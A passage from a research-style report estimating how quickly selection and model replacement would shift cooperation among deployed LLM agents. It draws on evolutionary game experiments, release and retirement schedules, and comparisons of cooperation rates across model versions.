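With fines, accuracy rose by 57 percentage points before the population had turned over once. Selection may not explain the whole rise, because accuracy also rose by 29 points in the control. The rise in the control was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but Pilgrim and colleagues do not rule out that rewriting a prompt tends to make it more thorough. Final accuracy was still significantly higher with fines than in the control. Charging for tokens gives clearer evidence of selection, because it moved both accuracy and length in the opposite direction from the control.

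Selection worked so fast because agents that performed poorly soon went bankrupt. A wrong answer costs an agent a net 400 units, so three wrong answers in a row at the start bankrupt it. An agent needs to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even, and the average agent in the first round was right 37 per cent of the time. In the market with a token charge, the average agent initially spent 309 units to earn 100 and could last about five rounds. It was still spending 160 to earn 100 in the last round, so this population was probably still changing. In eight of the ten runs with a token charge, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder.

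Cooperation games usually involve much weaker selection. An unconditional cooperator in groups of three with P = 0.2 earns only 1.6 per cent less than the residents. Selection also slows as a mixed population approaches its stable state, because the difference between the resident strategies' earnings shrinks to zero. The arithmetic market does not slow in this way, because an agent's balance does not depend on how the others behave. Its speed therefore indicates what harsh selection can do more than how fast selection would act on cooperation.

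The speed of selection also depends on the selection rule. Unlike the replicator equation, Vallinder and Hughes's rule discards the lower-scoring half however small the gap. Without chance variation, it would eliminate a strategy with a 1.6 per cent disadvantage almost at once. Real users' choices probably fall somewhere between these two rules, since many users would not notice a 1.6 per cent difference.

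The collapse in accuracy under the token charge was a side effect. Nobody in that market charged for mistakes, but agents that write less also calculate less reliably. Cooperation could decline in the same way if restraint on a shared service takes extra work, such as checking the current load before sending a request. Users who choose cheap agents might then select against restraint without ever comparing agents on it. Pilgrim and colleagues did not test this, but their result shows that such a side effect could appear within two or three turnovers.

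### Larger populations and larger groups

Twelve or twenty agents are few enough for luck to matter a lot. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 512 users, who each choose a model and an attitude, either cooperative or selfish. Users compare results and copy more successful users. The models wrote strategies for each attitude in advance as computer programs, so the simulation can run for many generations without calling the models again.

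They studied three group games:

- In the public goods game, contributions double in value and everyone shares them equally.
- In the collective-risk game, the group receives a benefit only if at least half its members contribute.
- In the fishery game, players harvest a stock that recovers only if they leave enough of it.

Two versions of the work used different selection rules, and the earlier one, from February 2026, contains more information about speed. In that version, the 64 most successful users keep their choices each generation. The other 448 each copy someone, favouring high earners, and then have a 10 per cent chance of a random change. A run stops when one combination of model and attitude reaches 75 per cent of the population, or after 200 generations.

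Selection was by far the quickest in the public goods game with groups of 64. All 100 runs reached the 75 per cent mark, after 14 generations on average, with selfish users of Claude Haiku 4.5 in the majority. That is about 12 turnovers, or some 120 generations in Eriksson and Lindgren's sense. Only 20 of 100 runs of the collective-risk game and 4 of 100 runs of the fishery game reached the mark at that size. In groups of four, none of the 300 runs reached it in any game.

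The payoffs explain part of this difference. A player in the public goods game contributes one unit, which is doubled and split equally among the group. The player gets back about 0.03 units in a group of 64 and 0.5 in a group of four. A cooperator therefore loses almost twice as much in the larger group, and selection against cooperation is stronger there.

However, the 75 per cent mark is an imperfect test of whether behaviour has stopped changing. Two models with similar selfish strategies could split the population indefinitely, and the run would count as unsettled even though behaviour had long been stable. In the collective-risk game with groups of four, selfish users of Claude Haiku 4.5 finished as the largest group in half the runs and selfish users of GPT 5 Mini in the other half. Random changes also introduced roughly 45 new choices every generation, which kept unsuccessful combinations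 in the population.

The current version runs for 2,000 generations with a much lower mutation rate of 0.25 per cent per gene, where a user's genes are their choice of model and attitude. If this rate applies to every user in each generation, about one user per generation changes model at random and about one changes attitude at random. The next table gives the results when each agent plays 16 games per generation. Willis and colleagues found little difference when agents played four. Welfare is how far the population gets from the worst possible group outcome towards the best, as a share of the gap between them.

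| Game | Groups of 4: cooperative users | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: cooperative users | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 63% | 10% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 19% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Fishery | 54% | 90% | 20% | 14% |

Larger groups did worse in every game, as Eriksson and Lindgren's model would predict. Welfare depends on more than the share of cooperative users, because an agent with selfish instructions may still cooperate when that benefits it. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's selfish strategies often start by cooperating, and they kept small groups in the fishery game productive even when most users had asked for selfish strategies.

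When Willis and colleagues strengthened selection by making users respond more sharply to differences in payoff, the share of cooperative users generally fell. A population of users who compare agents closely might settle sooner, but with less cooperation.

Willis and colleagues say that their simulations describe the states that attract the population, not how quickly it reaches them. The simulations also leave out brand loyalty and switching costs, which would make real users slower to switch. The 2,000 generations are therefore not a forecast of how long a real population would take to reach those states.

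In the abstract of the February version, Willis and colleagues also report that more recent models tended to produce worse outcomes than older ones when agents put individual gain first. The current version tests only Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, which are all fairly recent, so it does not compare newer models with older ones in the same way.

In some populations, cooperation may never settle at a stable level. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* describes 50 GPT-4o agents that played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on various networks for 100 generations, with strategies written as prompts that were copied and mutated. Cooperation persisted throughout, but its level swung widely when every agent was linked to every other or when all links ran through one central agent. In populations like these, cooperation measured after ten generations could be high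 or low, depending on where in a swing the experiment stopped.

### Whether agents adapt without selection

Selection would matter less if agents adjusted their own behavior well, because a population might then recover within a few rounds of play, long before any user had switched models. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham et al., 2026) tested five models for this flexibility: Qwen3-235B, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

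Six players start with 40 units each and may put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below the target of 120 units, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with a known probability. An equal split of the target is 20 units per player. Reaching the target gives the group a higher expected payoff than contributing nothing only if the probability of catastrophe exceeds one half.

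When copies of the same model played together, four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every positive level of risk, and their average contributions differed by at most 0.2 units between low and high risk. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk, even though contributing could then only lose money. When people played this game in an earlier experiment, half of the groups met the target at 90 per cent risk and none did at 10 per cent.

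The models did respond to other players. Huynh and colleagues had each model play alongside five scripted partners and compared its play with the best possible response. In games where the partners gave fixed amounts, partner type explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok 4.20. The level of risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5 per cent, whereas it would have explained half for a player who always made the best response.

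The models made the best response in only 186 of the 1,000 scripted games, and in all 186 the best response happened to be the equal split. Qwen3-235B gave more when its partners gave nothing. With five partners who each gave their fair share, it contributed for nine rounds and stopped in the tenth, so the group almost always missed its target by one contribution. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite behaved more sensibly, and largely stopped contributing once they could no longer change the outcome.

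An agent that cuts its contribution after seeing others defect can spread or contain the damage within a single game. But a rule that works badly in its environment, such as not contributing in the last round, seems to stay in place until someone changes the prompt or the model. The experiment covers only single games of ten rounds, and agents that remember earlier games might learn to do better. For agents like these five, users and developers would have to make much of the long-run adjustment.

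The model users then favour depends on whom they compare themselves with. Huynh and colleagues used the measured payoffs to simulate imitation, assuming that mutations are rare. If the population is a single group of six, imitation favours Qwen3-235B, because the player who gives the least in a group keeps the most. At 90 per cent risk, 47 per cent of groups then reach the target, compared with 76 per cent if users picked a model at random. In a randomly mixed population of 30, imitation favours Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk, and the switch from Qwen3-235B occurs at a population of seven or eight agents. The same models won under stronger selection, but not under weak selection or when one of the five models was missing.

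### Converting generations into calendar time

None of these experiments specifies how many days a generation lasts. For the replicator equation, generations are easy to convert into months if users choose agents by the agents' payoffs in the game. A tenth of the population is reselected in each generation, so if a share s of users makes a fresh choice each month, a generation lasts 0.1/s months. But s is hard to find because it should count only choices that depend on how well agents perform, which excludes users who move to a new version because the old one has shut down.

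Data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers access hundreds of models, suggest that some users adopt new models quickly. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, followed three releases between January and April 2025 and found that use of each new model jumped at first and stabilised within a few weeks. *State of AI* (2026) reports the same pattern for models with publicly available weights. Capable new models gained significant use within weeks, and the developer MiniMax went from no traffic to substantial traffic in one quarter.

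Rapid adoption of a new model does not necessarily mean rapid selection between rivals. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Fradkin saw use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fall but no obvious change in use of DeepSeek or GPT-4o. After two Gemini releases, no competing model clearly lost use. The marketplace grew about fivefold in those three months, so a model could lose share without losing users. Selection can still occur during growth if new users choose the agents that perform best.

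A large price difference can shift the market within a year. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, handled about 80 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic between May and September 2025. They cost around six times as much as open models, which reached about 90 per cent of their performance. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US laboratories handled 23 per cent. The later figure excludes other closed models, so the two are not fully comparable, but if they were, the ratio of closed to open traffic would have halved roughly every three months. A sixfold difference in price is also much easier to notice than a slightly better record on a shared booking service.

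Most applications outside such marketplaces probably move more slowly. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public code on GitHub for applications that had to replace a model because OpenAI, Anthropic or Google was withdrawing it. The median application changed models 158 days after the announcement and 39 days after the shutdown. Of the migrations with a named destination, only 8 per cent went to a different provider, and another 16 per cent added a second provider alongside the first. Applications that had broken were no more likely to leave their provider than those that had not.

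Kim also found little sign that developers compared the alternatives. Only 4.5 per cent of the code changes mentioned an evaluation or a test suite, and 11 per cent added a line of code that checks results. Most developers replaced the old model's name with that of its designated successor, so the many replacements involved very little selection.

Individual users have more opportunity to compare assistants. In a survey in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82 per cent of 170 active users reported using at least two AI assistants, and the average was 2.8. Someone with several assistants can move a task from one to another with little effort. However, the sample was fairly tech-savvy, and the survey does not show how often people changed their main assistant or whether they could tell how it treated other users' assistants.

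The next table converts three settling times from Eriksson and Lindgren's model under different assumptions about users. The first row is based on a generous reading of the marketplace data. The last row applies if every application faces one forced migration a year and the 8 per cent who change provider do so only because of how agents perform in the game.

| Users who choose again by performance | Length of a generation | Pairs, tit-for-tat (10 generations) | Groups of three, P = 0.37 (67 generations) | Groups of three, P = 0.2 (423 generations) |
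|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, every month | 3 days | 1 month | 7 months | 3.5 years |
| 10%, every month | 1 month | 10 months | 5.6 years | 35 years |
| 8%, every year | 15 months | 12.5 years | 84 years | 530 years |

Even the first row is optimistic, because it assumes that users judge assistants only by their results on the shared service. But if users all follow one public ranking, they could react much more sharply than the replicator equation assumes, as in the donor game, where the poorer half of agents is discarded. Developers could also speed up the change by correcting a badly behaved agent for everyone at once, without waiting for users to leave.

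Better data could narrow the range. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) finds old and new versions in use side by side, and notes that a strong claim about inertia would require following groups of users as they migrate or measuring how long each version stays in use. To study selection on cooperation, such records would also have to show how an agent behaved before its user left it. The operator of a shared service may be well placed to collect these records, since it sees how many requests each assistant sends and may also see when a customer changes assistants.

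## Measuring how often deployed agents are replaced

A settling time in months means little without knowing how many agents are replaced each month. Release dates are the easiest place to start because developers publish them, but a release does not by itself replace any agent that is already deployed.

### How often new versions come out

Developers sell models in several lines that differ in size and price. An agent built on one line usually moves to a later version of the same line, so the table tracks lines rather than companies. Anthropic makes Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, and OpenAI makes the GPT models. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so anyone with the hardware can run them.

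| Period | Claude Opus | Claude Sonnet | GPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2025 | | 3.7 (24 Feb) | 4.5 preview (27 Feb) | |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | 4 (14 May) | 4 (14 May) | 4.1 (14 Apr) | |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | 4.1 (5 Aug) | 4.5 (29 Sep) | 5 (7 Aug) | |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | 4.5 (1 Nov) | | 5.1 (13 Nov), 5.2 (11 Dec) | V3.2 (1 Dec) |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | 4.6 (5 Feb) | 4.6 (17 Feb) | 5.4 (5 Mar) | |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | 4.7 (16 Apr), 4.8 (28 May) | 5 (30 Jun) | 5.5 (24 Apr) | V4 previews (24 Apr) |
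| Jul–Sep 2026 | 5 (24 Jul), 5.5 (22 Sep) | 5.5 (28 Sep) | 5.6 (9 Jul), 6 (3 Sep), 6.1 (29 Sep) | V4-Flash (31 Jul), V4-Pro (13 Aug) |
| Oct–Nov 2026 | | | 6.2 (17 Nov) | |

The GPT dates come from OpenAI's *Changelog*, except for the GPT-6.2 date, which comes from *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). The dates for DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 come from DeepSeek's *Transparency* page. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the earliest day each current Claude model might retire, which appears to be one year after its release, so the 2026 Claude dates are set one year before that day. Most of the 2025 Claude dates come from the models' names and can be a few weeks earlier than the release. The table leaves out specialised models and earlier DeepSeek versions such as R1-0528 and V3.1.

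| Line | Median interval between versions | Time between major versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 70 days | 14 months (4 to 5) |
| Claude Sonnet | 133 days | 13 months (4 to 5) |
| GPT | 53 days | 13 months (5 to 6) |
| DeepSeek | 111 days | about 16 months (V3 to V4) |

DeepSeek's median comes from only three intervals, one from V3.2 to V4 and one from each of the two V4 previews to its final version. Releases have also become more frequent. The first three gaps between Opus versions were all longer than 80 days, and the last three were 60 days or less. GPT-6.1 Sol came one week after GPT-6 Sol. Anthropic had twelve release days between February and November 2026, with a median gap of 21 days, counting all its model lines but excluding one preview.

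Major versions are thus more than a year apart, with minor ones every two to four months. But developers decide what gets a new version number. In July 2026, DeepSeek redid the post-training of V4-Flash, the later stage of training that does much to shape how a model behaves. It kept the architecture and size the same and added only a date to the model's name.

### Pinned versions and moving names

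The model name that an agent's software sends with each request determines whether a new release reaches the agent. Some names stand for one fixed version. Anthropic says that all Claude names since the 4.6 generation work this way, and that it gives each new version a new name instead of changing the weights or configuration behind an existing one. An agent that uses such a name is pinned, meaning that it stays on the same model until someone edits the name or the provider withdraws the model.

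Other names are aliases, which the provider can redirect to a newer model. Anthropic used to offer several, which typically moved to a new model within a week of its release, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. OpenAI has one called chat-latest, which follows the model in ChatGPT. It was introduced on 5 May 2026, and OpenAI changed the model behind it on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October, so each model stayed in place for a median of 35 days. OpenAI recommends its versioned models for production, so a careful developer would not build a booking assistant on chat-latest.

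A model name that looks fixed can be an alias, which the provider can point to a different model. In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed two old names, deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner, to V4-Flash and scheduled both to stop working three months later. DeepSeek (2026) launched the final V4-Pro in August with its model names unchanged, and TechNode reports that deepseek-v4-pro now points to the August version. Any agent that had used the preview under that name changed models without anyone editing its code.

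An agent can also change while its pinned model name stays the same. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna read images. It kept the names but advised developers who send images to rerun their evaluations. With open-weight models, the service can also vary by host. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* finds that hosts offering nominally the same model differ in speed, in the length of text they accept and in how they report errors. It also cites work on testing whether a host has compressed or fine-tuned the model it advertises.

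In *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025) scanned 200 open-source Python systems that use language models and found unpinned model names, or aliases, in 72 of them (36 per cent). They checked 23 of the scanner's alerts by hand and confirmed 22, but did not measure how many cases it missed. Their figure counts every program equally, regardless of how many users it has. It also predates Claude 4.6, whose undated model names could be mistaken for aliases.

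### Retirement dates and what happens after them

Pinning postpones a replacement but seldom prevents it, because providers retire old models.

| Model | Released | Shutdown | Lifetime | Later versions in its line before shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Feb 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 12 months | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2026 | 12 months | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | 14 months | 3 |
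| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 16 months | 8 |

A developer who pinned an agent to GPT-5 at its release could stay on it through eight later versions, but has to switch by 11 December 2026. OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the successor. A developer who follows this recommendation replaces the agent's model once, whereas one who adopted every version replaced it seven times to reach the same model.

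Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI promises six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but previews may get as little as two weeks. The retirement date can also depend on the host. An answer on Microsoft Learn (2026) lists GPT-5's retirement date on Microsoft's cloud as 5 February 2027, eight weeks after OpenAI's. Microsoft also sometimes replaces a model in stages. Intertwinesys' *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* records that Microsoft began automatically upgrading standard GPT-4o deployments on 9 March 2026, three weeks before their retirement, and gave other deployment types until October.

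People who run open-weight models on their own machines have no deadline for replacing them. Willison (2026) notes in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* that DeepSeek's April, July and August releases are all available for download. An operator can therefore keep using any of them for as long as the hardware lasts.

Kim estimates that developers made 82 per cent of migrations away from retired models after the shutdown date. Longer notice seems to help. The late share was 89 per cent for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, and 13 per cent for an OpenAI interface with a year's notice. Replacing that interface also took more work than changing a model name, which may have encouraged developers to plan ahead.

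Only 9 per cent of late migrations came within a week of the shutdown, 27 per cent within a month and 55 per cent within three months. Even so, the first week after three of the Claude shutdowns had 25 times as many migrations as a typical week before them. Requests to a retired model fail, so a shutdown can remove many agents from a shared service in one day, and they then return on newer models over several months. Assistants that people rely on probably return faster than the applications in Kim's data, because only 40 per cent of the late migrations were repairs to something in production, and some of the applications may not have been in active use.

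### Users who leave and users who stay

Where changing models is easy, many users move long before any deadline. *State of AI* tracked OpenRouter users, grouped by the month they started using a model. About 40 per cent of early users of Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, who were among the most loyal groups, were still using the model in the fifth month. If they left at a steady rate, about 4 per cent of those remaining left each week. Tunguz (2025), an investor who writes about the same data, says most models lose 60 to 70 per cent of their users within the first month.

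These figures overstate how often agents are replaced. Someone who briefly tries a new model and then goes back to their usual one counts as a lost user of the new model, although no working agent has changed. Several groups of DeepSeek users also grew again after shrinking, which *State of AI* attributes to people returning after trying alternatives.

The newest models do not take over the whole market either. Tunguz (2026) reports that 84 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter in August 2026 went to models that were not state of the art. Many of those models are popular because they are cheap, so the figure does not measure how many people keep using old versions out of attachment. Some people are clearly attached to them, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes a movement of users who fought to keep GPT-4o. Two 2024 versions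 of that model remain available to developers until January 2027.

### Other events that change an agent

Besides its model, an agent has a system prompt, a set of tools and usually some memory of earlier work, and changing any of these can alter what it does.

| Event | Agents it touches | Do they change together? | Publicly visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider redirects an alias | All that use the name | Yes | Usually, in a changelog |
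| Provider alters a model under the same name | All on that model | Yes | Sometimes |
| Provider retires a model | All still on it | They stop together and return separately | Yes |
| Developer chooses a new model | Those of one application | Usually | Only if the code is public |
| Fine-tuning | Those of one organisation | Usually | Rarely |
| Fork of open weights | Those whose operators adopt it | No | The weights often, their users rarely |
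| Edited system prompt | From one agent to a whole product | If they share the prompt | Rarely |
| New tools | From one session to a whole application | If they share the tool list | Rarely |
| Cleared or shortened memory | Usually one | No | No |

Prompt edits may be the most important of the hidden changes. In Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market, new agents differed from old ones only in their prompts, so a log of model versions would have recorded no change.

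An agent's tools and memory can change while it is working. Since 30 October 2026, developers using OpenAI's service for running agents have been able to swap an agent's tools mid-session, and some of the new tools take effect the next time the agent calls the model. The service also now shortens an agent's record of a long session in the background by default. This saves space but could remove information about what others did, which a conditional cooperator needs.

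Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on one's own examples, is becoming less common among OpenAI's customers because the company is closing its self-service option. OpenAI has already shut out organisations that had not used it recently, and the remaining customers cannot start new training after 6 January 2027. OpenAI also retires fine-tuned models with the model they were built on, so one retirement date can end many private variants at once. Developers can still retrain models that have open weights. An operator who downloads a fork (a modified copy of a model) and runs it privately need not tell anyone, so it is hard to find out how many agents use it.

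### Estimating the share replaced each week

These pieces can be combined into an estimate for a particular population. Let s be the share of agents in a group and T the average number of weeks between replacements in that group. The share of the whole population replaced in an average week is then

s₁/T₁ + s₂/T₂ + s₃/T₃ + …

T has to be the mean interval between replacements rather than the median, because a few long gaps lower the number of replacements per year and only the mean reflects them. For the GPT line, the mean is 63 days and the median 53.

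The estimate takes five steps:

1. Decide which agents belong to the population, and whether to count agents or requests. Marketplace data count tokens, so heavy users dominate them.
2. Divide the agents by what makes them change models: an alias, a developer's decision or a retirement.
3. Estimate the average interval for each group from changelogs, release dates and retirement dates.
4. Add prompt edits and other changes, and count changes that happen together only once.
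5. Work out the largest share that could change in one week, since the average conceals it.

Suppose that, of 1,000 assistants on the booking service, 360 use aliases, the same share as in Mahmoudi and colleagues' sample, and that these aliases switch to new models as often as chat-latest did. The other 640 are pinned to a specific version. The developers of 320 of these adopt every new version, at the average pace of the Claude Sonnet line. The developers of the remaining 320 switch only when their current version is retired, which happens once a year.

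| Group | Assistants | Average interval | Replacements per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use an alias | 360 | 5.5 weeks | 65 |
| Pinned, developer adopts each version | 320 | 16.6 weeks | 19 |
| Pinned until retirement | 320 | 52 weeks | 6 |
| All | 1,000 | | 90 |

About 9 per cent of the assistants would get a new model in an average week. This figure depends mostly on how many assistants use an alias. It would be 18 per cent if they all did, and 4 per cent if none did and the pinned assistants were still split equally. If every assistant waited until its model was retired, it would be 2 per cent. Commercial booking assistants may well be pinned more often than open-source projects, in which case the lower figures are more accurate.

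Prompt edits could nearly double the estimate. If each developer rewrites the system prompt every 13 weeks, another 77 assistants change per week, which brings the total to about 17 per cent. This total includes little double counting, since only 8 per cent of the migrations in Kim's data mention a change of prompt. But the 13 weeks is a guess, and the operator of the booking service could not check it from outside. The rates of prompt edits and model replacements are better kept separate, because a reworded prompt and a new model may not be equally likely to change how an assistant treats the others.

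The changes are also less evenly spread than the weekly average suggests. If all 360 assistants on aliases use the same alias, they all change on the day it moves, and more than a third of the population gets a new model that week. In the four or five weeks before the next move, the weekly figure is between 2 and 3 per cent, unless a model is retired.

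## Measuring how much a new version changes cooperation

The 1,000 assistants on the booking service went through about 90 model replacements a week. Only replacements that change how an assistant cooperates count towards the effective mutation rate. The rest count as inheritance because the new version holds back in the same situations as the old one.

Suppose that a fifth of model replacements change cooperation, along with one in twenty of the 77 weekly prompt edits. The effective mutation rate is then

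90 × 0.20 + 77 × 0.05 ≈ 22 assistants a week,

or 2.2 per cent of the population, although about 17 per cent changed in some way.

That fifth is a share of the agents replaced, not of releases. If one release in ten changes cooperation but half of all replacements install that release, the share is a half. Measuring the share also requires deciding how large a difference counts as a change, because language models seldom switch completely from one rule to another. The old version might cooperate in 65 per cent of rounds, for example, and the new one in 60 per cent.

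### Old and new models under selection

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) compared newer models with their predecessors by repeating an experiment from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model writes 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in plain English for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model then translates each strategy into a short computer program. The experiment uses three prompt styles. The default prompt describes the game openly. Under "Refine", the model criticises its default strategy and rewrites it. "Prose" disguises the game as something like a trade negotiation.

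The programs first play each other in a tournament with matches of 1,000 rounds. Two cooperators get 3 points each per round and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner nothing. A simulation called a Moran process then shows which attitude selection favours. It starts with 12 players, each with one attitude, and repeats these steps:

1. Every player plays a match against every other, using a random program from the 25 for its attitude.
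2. The simulation picks one player to copy, with a chance proportional to its total payoff.
3. The copy replaces a player picked at random.

The process stops when all 12 players have the same attitude. It has no mutation, so an attitude that dies out never returns. One turnover is 12 steps. An example run in the 2025 experiment ended after 29 steps, or about two and a half turnovers.

Luck matters a lot among 12 players, so Zúñiga Bolívar ran the process 500 times for each condition and counted how often each attitude took over the population. This frequency estimates the attitude's fixation probability. *Discrete Event Population Updates* (2026) uses the same method, with 2,000 trials, for customers who switch between queues. If attitude had no effect on payoffs, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share of the population. Aggressive players would then take over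 in a third of runs that start with four players of each kind, and in two thirds of runs that start with eight aggressive players and two of each other kind.

The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with only aggressive players, for the older and then the newer model. In the runs with noise, each action has a 10 per cent chance of being reversed.

| Models | Prompt style | Equal mix | Equal mix, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
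|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet → Sonnet 4.6 | Default | 4 → 2 | 15 → 24 | 36 → 12 | 41 → 60 |
| | Prose | 14 → 5 | 17 → 28 | 41 → 32 | 61 → 64 |
| | Refine | 16 → 23 | 37 → 29 | 50 → 59 | 60 → 62 |
| GPT-4o → GPT-5.4 Mini | Default | 14 → 2 | 16 → 14 | 66 → 22 | 59 → 52 |
| | Prose | 13 → 12 | 23 → 31 | 35 → 46 | 60 → 66 |
| | Refine | 19 → 4 | 28 → 25 | 49 → 28 | 63 → 60 |

With the default prompt and an equal mix, the two Claude versions behave almost identically, which Zúñiga Bolívar takes as a sign that updates don't change the basic cooperative tendency. But with the same prompt and an aggressive majority, aggressive wins fell from 36 to 12 per cent between versions, and with noise added they rose from 41 to 60 per cent. A developer who had tested only the equal mix would have classed the new version as a case of inheritance.

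Some of the changes are sampling error. The older figures probably come from 100 runs per condition, which gives each one a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. If so, about ten of the 24 changes are larger than sampling error would normally produce. Chance alone would produce about one change that large.

The tournament payoffs explain the large shifts under an aggressive majority. The next table shows what each kind of player earns per round at the start of those runs, calculated from those payoffs with the default prompt and no noise.

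| Model | Aggressive player earns | Cooperative player earns | Runs won by aggressive players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.94 | 1.94 | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.51 | 1.84 | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.04 | 1.58 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.32 | 2.19 | 12% |

GPT-4o's aggressive players earned as much as its cooperators and won almost exactly two thirds of runs, the share expected by chance. The newer models wrote aggressive strategies that cooperated less, which made them less successful. Two aggressive GPT-4o players cooperated with each other in 30 per cent of rounds, but two aggressive players from GPT-5.4 Mini or Sonnet 4.6 almost never did, so they earned only about 1 point per round in a population made up mostly of aggressive players.

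The prompt style can matter as much as the model version. For Sonnet 4.6 with an aggressive majority, aggressive players won 12 per cent of runs with the default prompt and 59 per cent after refinement. That gap is bigger than any between an old and a new model in the table. Refinement has the model rewrite its whole strategy, which is a larger change than most prompt edits, but the result is a reason not to assume that prompt edits are harmless.

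Whether the newer model appears to withstand noise better also depends on the measure. Noise reduced the share of runs that cooperative players won by an average of 6 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6 and 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although Zúñiga Bolívar found that the difference was not statistically significant. But noise raised the share that aggressive players won by 17 points for Sonnet 4.6 and 12 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Aggressive wins are the better measure here because cooperative and neutral players almost always cooperate with each other, so it matters little which of them wins.

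### What the comparison cannot separate

The two pairs of models are only loosely matched. Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5 between the two Claude versions, so several changes could have partly cancelled out without showing in the table. GPT-5.4 Mini is a small model, while GPT-4o was once OpenAI's main model. The experiments also used different models to turn strategies into code. Willis and colleagues used GPT-4o for every strategy in the 2025 experiment, whereas Zúñiga Bolívar used each developer's own model.

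All 500 runs of a condition also draw on the same 75 strategies. More runs make the result more precise for those strategies, but they do not show what would happen if the model wrote a new set. The set can change the result. In the first version of Zúñiga Bolívar's paper, one of Gemini 3.1 Pro's sets contained only 7 strategies and another only 21. With full sets, the most common winner after refinement changed from neutral to cooperative.

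The games have only two players, so they cannot show how many others must cooperate for an agent to keep cooperating. Trigger strategies differ in this threshold. Every population also uses a single model, so the experiment compares a population of old agents with a population of new ones, while a real service has both at once.

### Consecutive versions in the same games

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, avoided some of these problems by giving 25 models the same set of games. The models chose their moves round by round and were not told to be aggressive or cooperative. Ten of the games involve cooperation, including versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game. The next table pairs consecutive versions from Affonso's results. The margins are 95 per cent intervals calculated from the reported spread,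 treating each game as independent.

| Line | Versions | Cooperation rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.5 → 4.6 | 70% → 72% | +1 ± 11 |
| Claude Sonnet | 4.5 → 4.6 | 69% → 71% | +2 ± 10 |
| GPT | 5.3 → 5.4 | 23% → 48% | +25 ± 11 |
| Gemini Pro | 3 → 3.1 | 56% → 36% | −21 ± 14 |
| GPT Mini | 4o → 4.1 | 50% → 39% | −12 ± 5 |
| GPT Mini | 4.1 → 5 | 39% → 6% | −32 ± 4 |
| GPT Nano | 4.1 → 5 | 15% → 2% | −14 ± 2 |
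| Gemini Flash | 2.0 → 2.5 | 8% → 29% | +20 ± 3 |
| Gemini Flash | 2.5 → 3 | 29% → 57% | +28 ± 4 |

Seven of the nine changes exceed 10 points, some toward more cooperation and some toward less. Even a minor version update can bring a large change, as with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The GPT Mini line became much less cooperative between 4o and 5, yet GPT-5.4 Mini did well in Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment. These two results are compatible because a model may defect when left to itself and still write good cooperative strategies when a user asks for them.

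A new version's strategy can also change while its average cooperation rate stays the same. Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated about equally often overall, but in the last of ten rounds, when nobody could retaliate, Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 32 per cent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated 59 per cent of the time. The difference would matter on a service where assistants know when their dealings with each other will end.

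If replacements at the booking service changed cooperation as often as the nine pairs did, 70 of the 90 weekly replacements would be mutations. Two of the four pairs of larger models changed by more than 10 points, and at that rate the number would be 45. The effective mutation rate would then be between 4.5 and 7 per cent a week before counting prompt edits. This estimate is rough because nine pairs from three developers are a small sample, and the rate depends heavily on which models the assistants use. It could be close to zero if all the assistants moved from one of these Claude versions to the next.

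### Differences between developers

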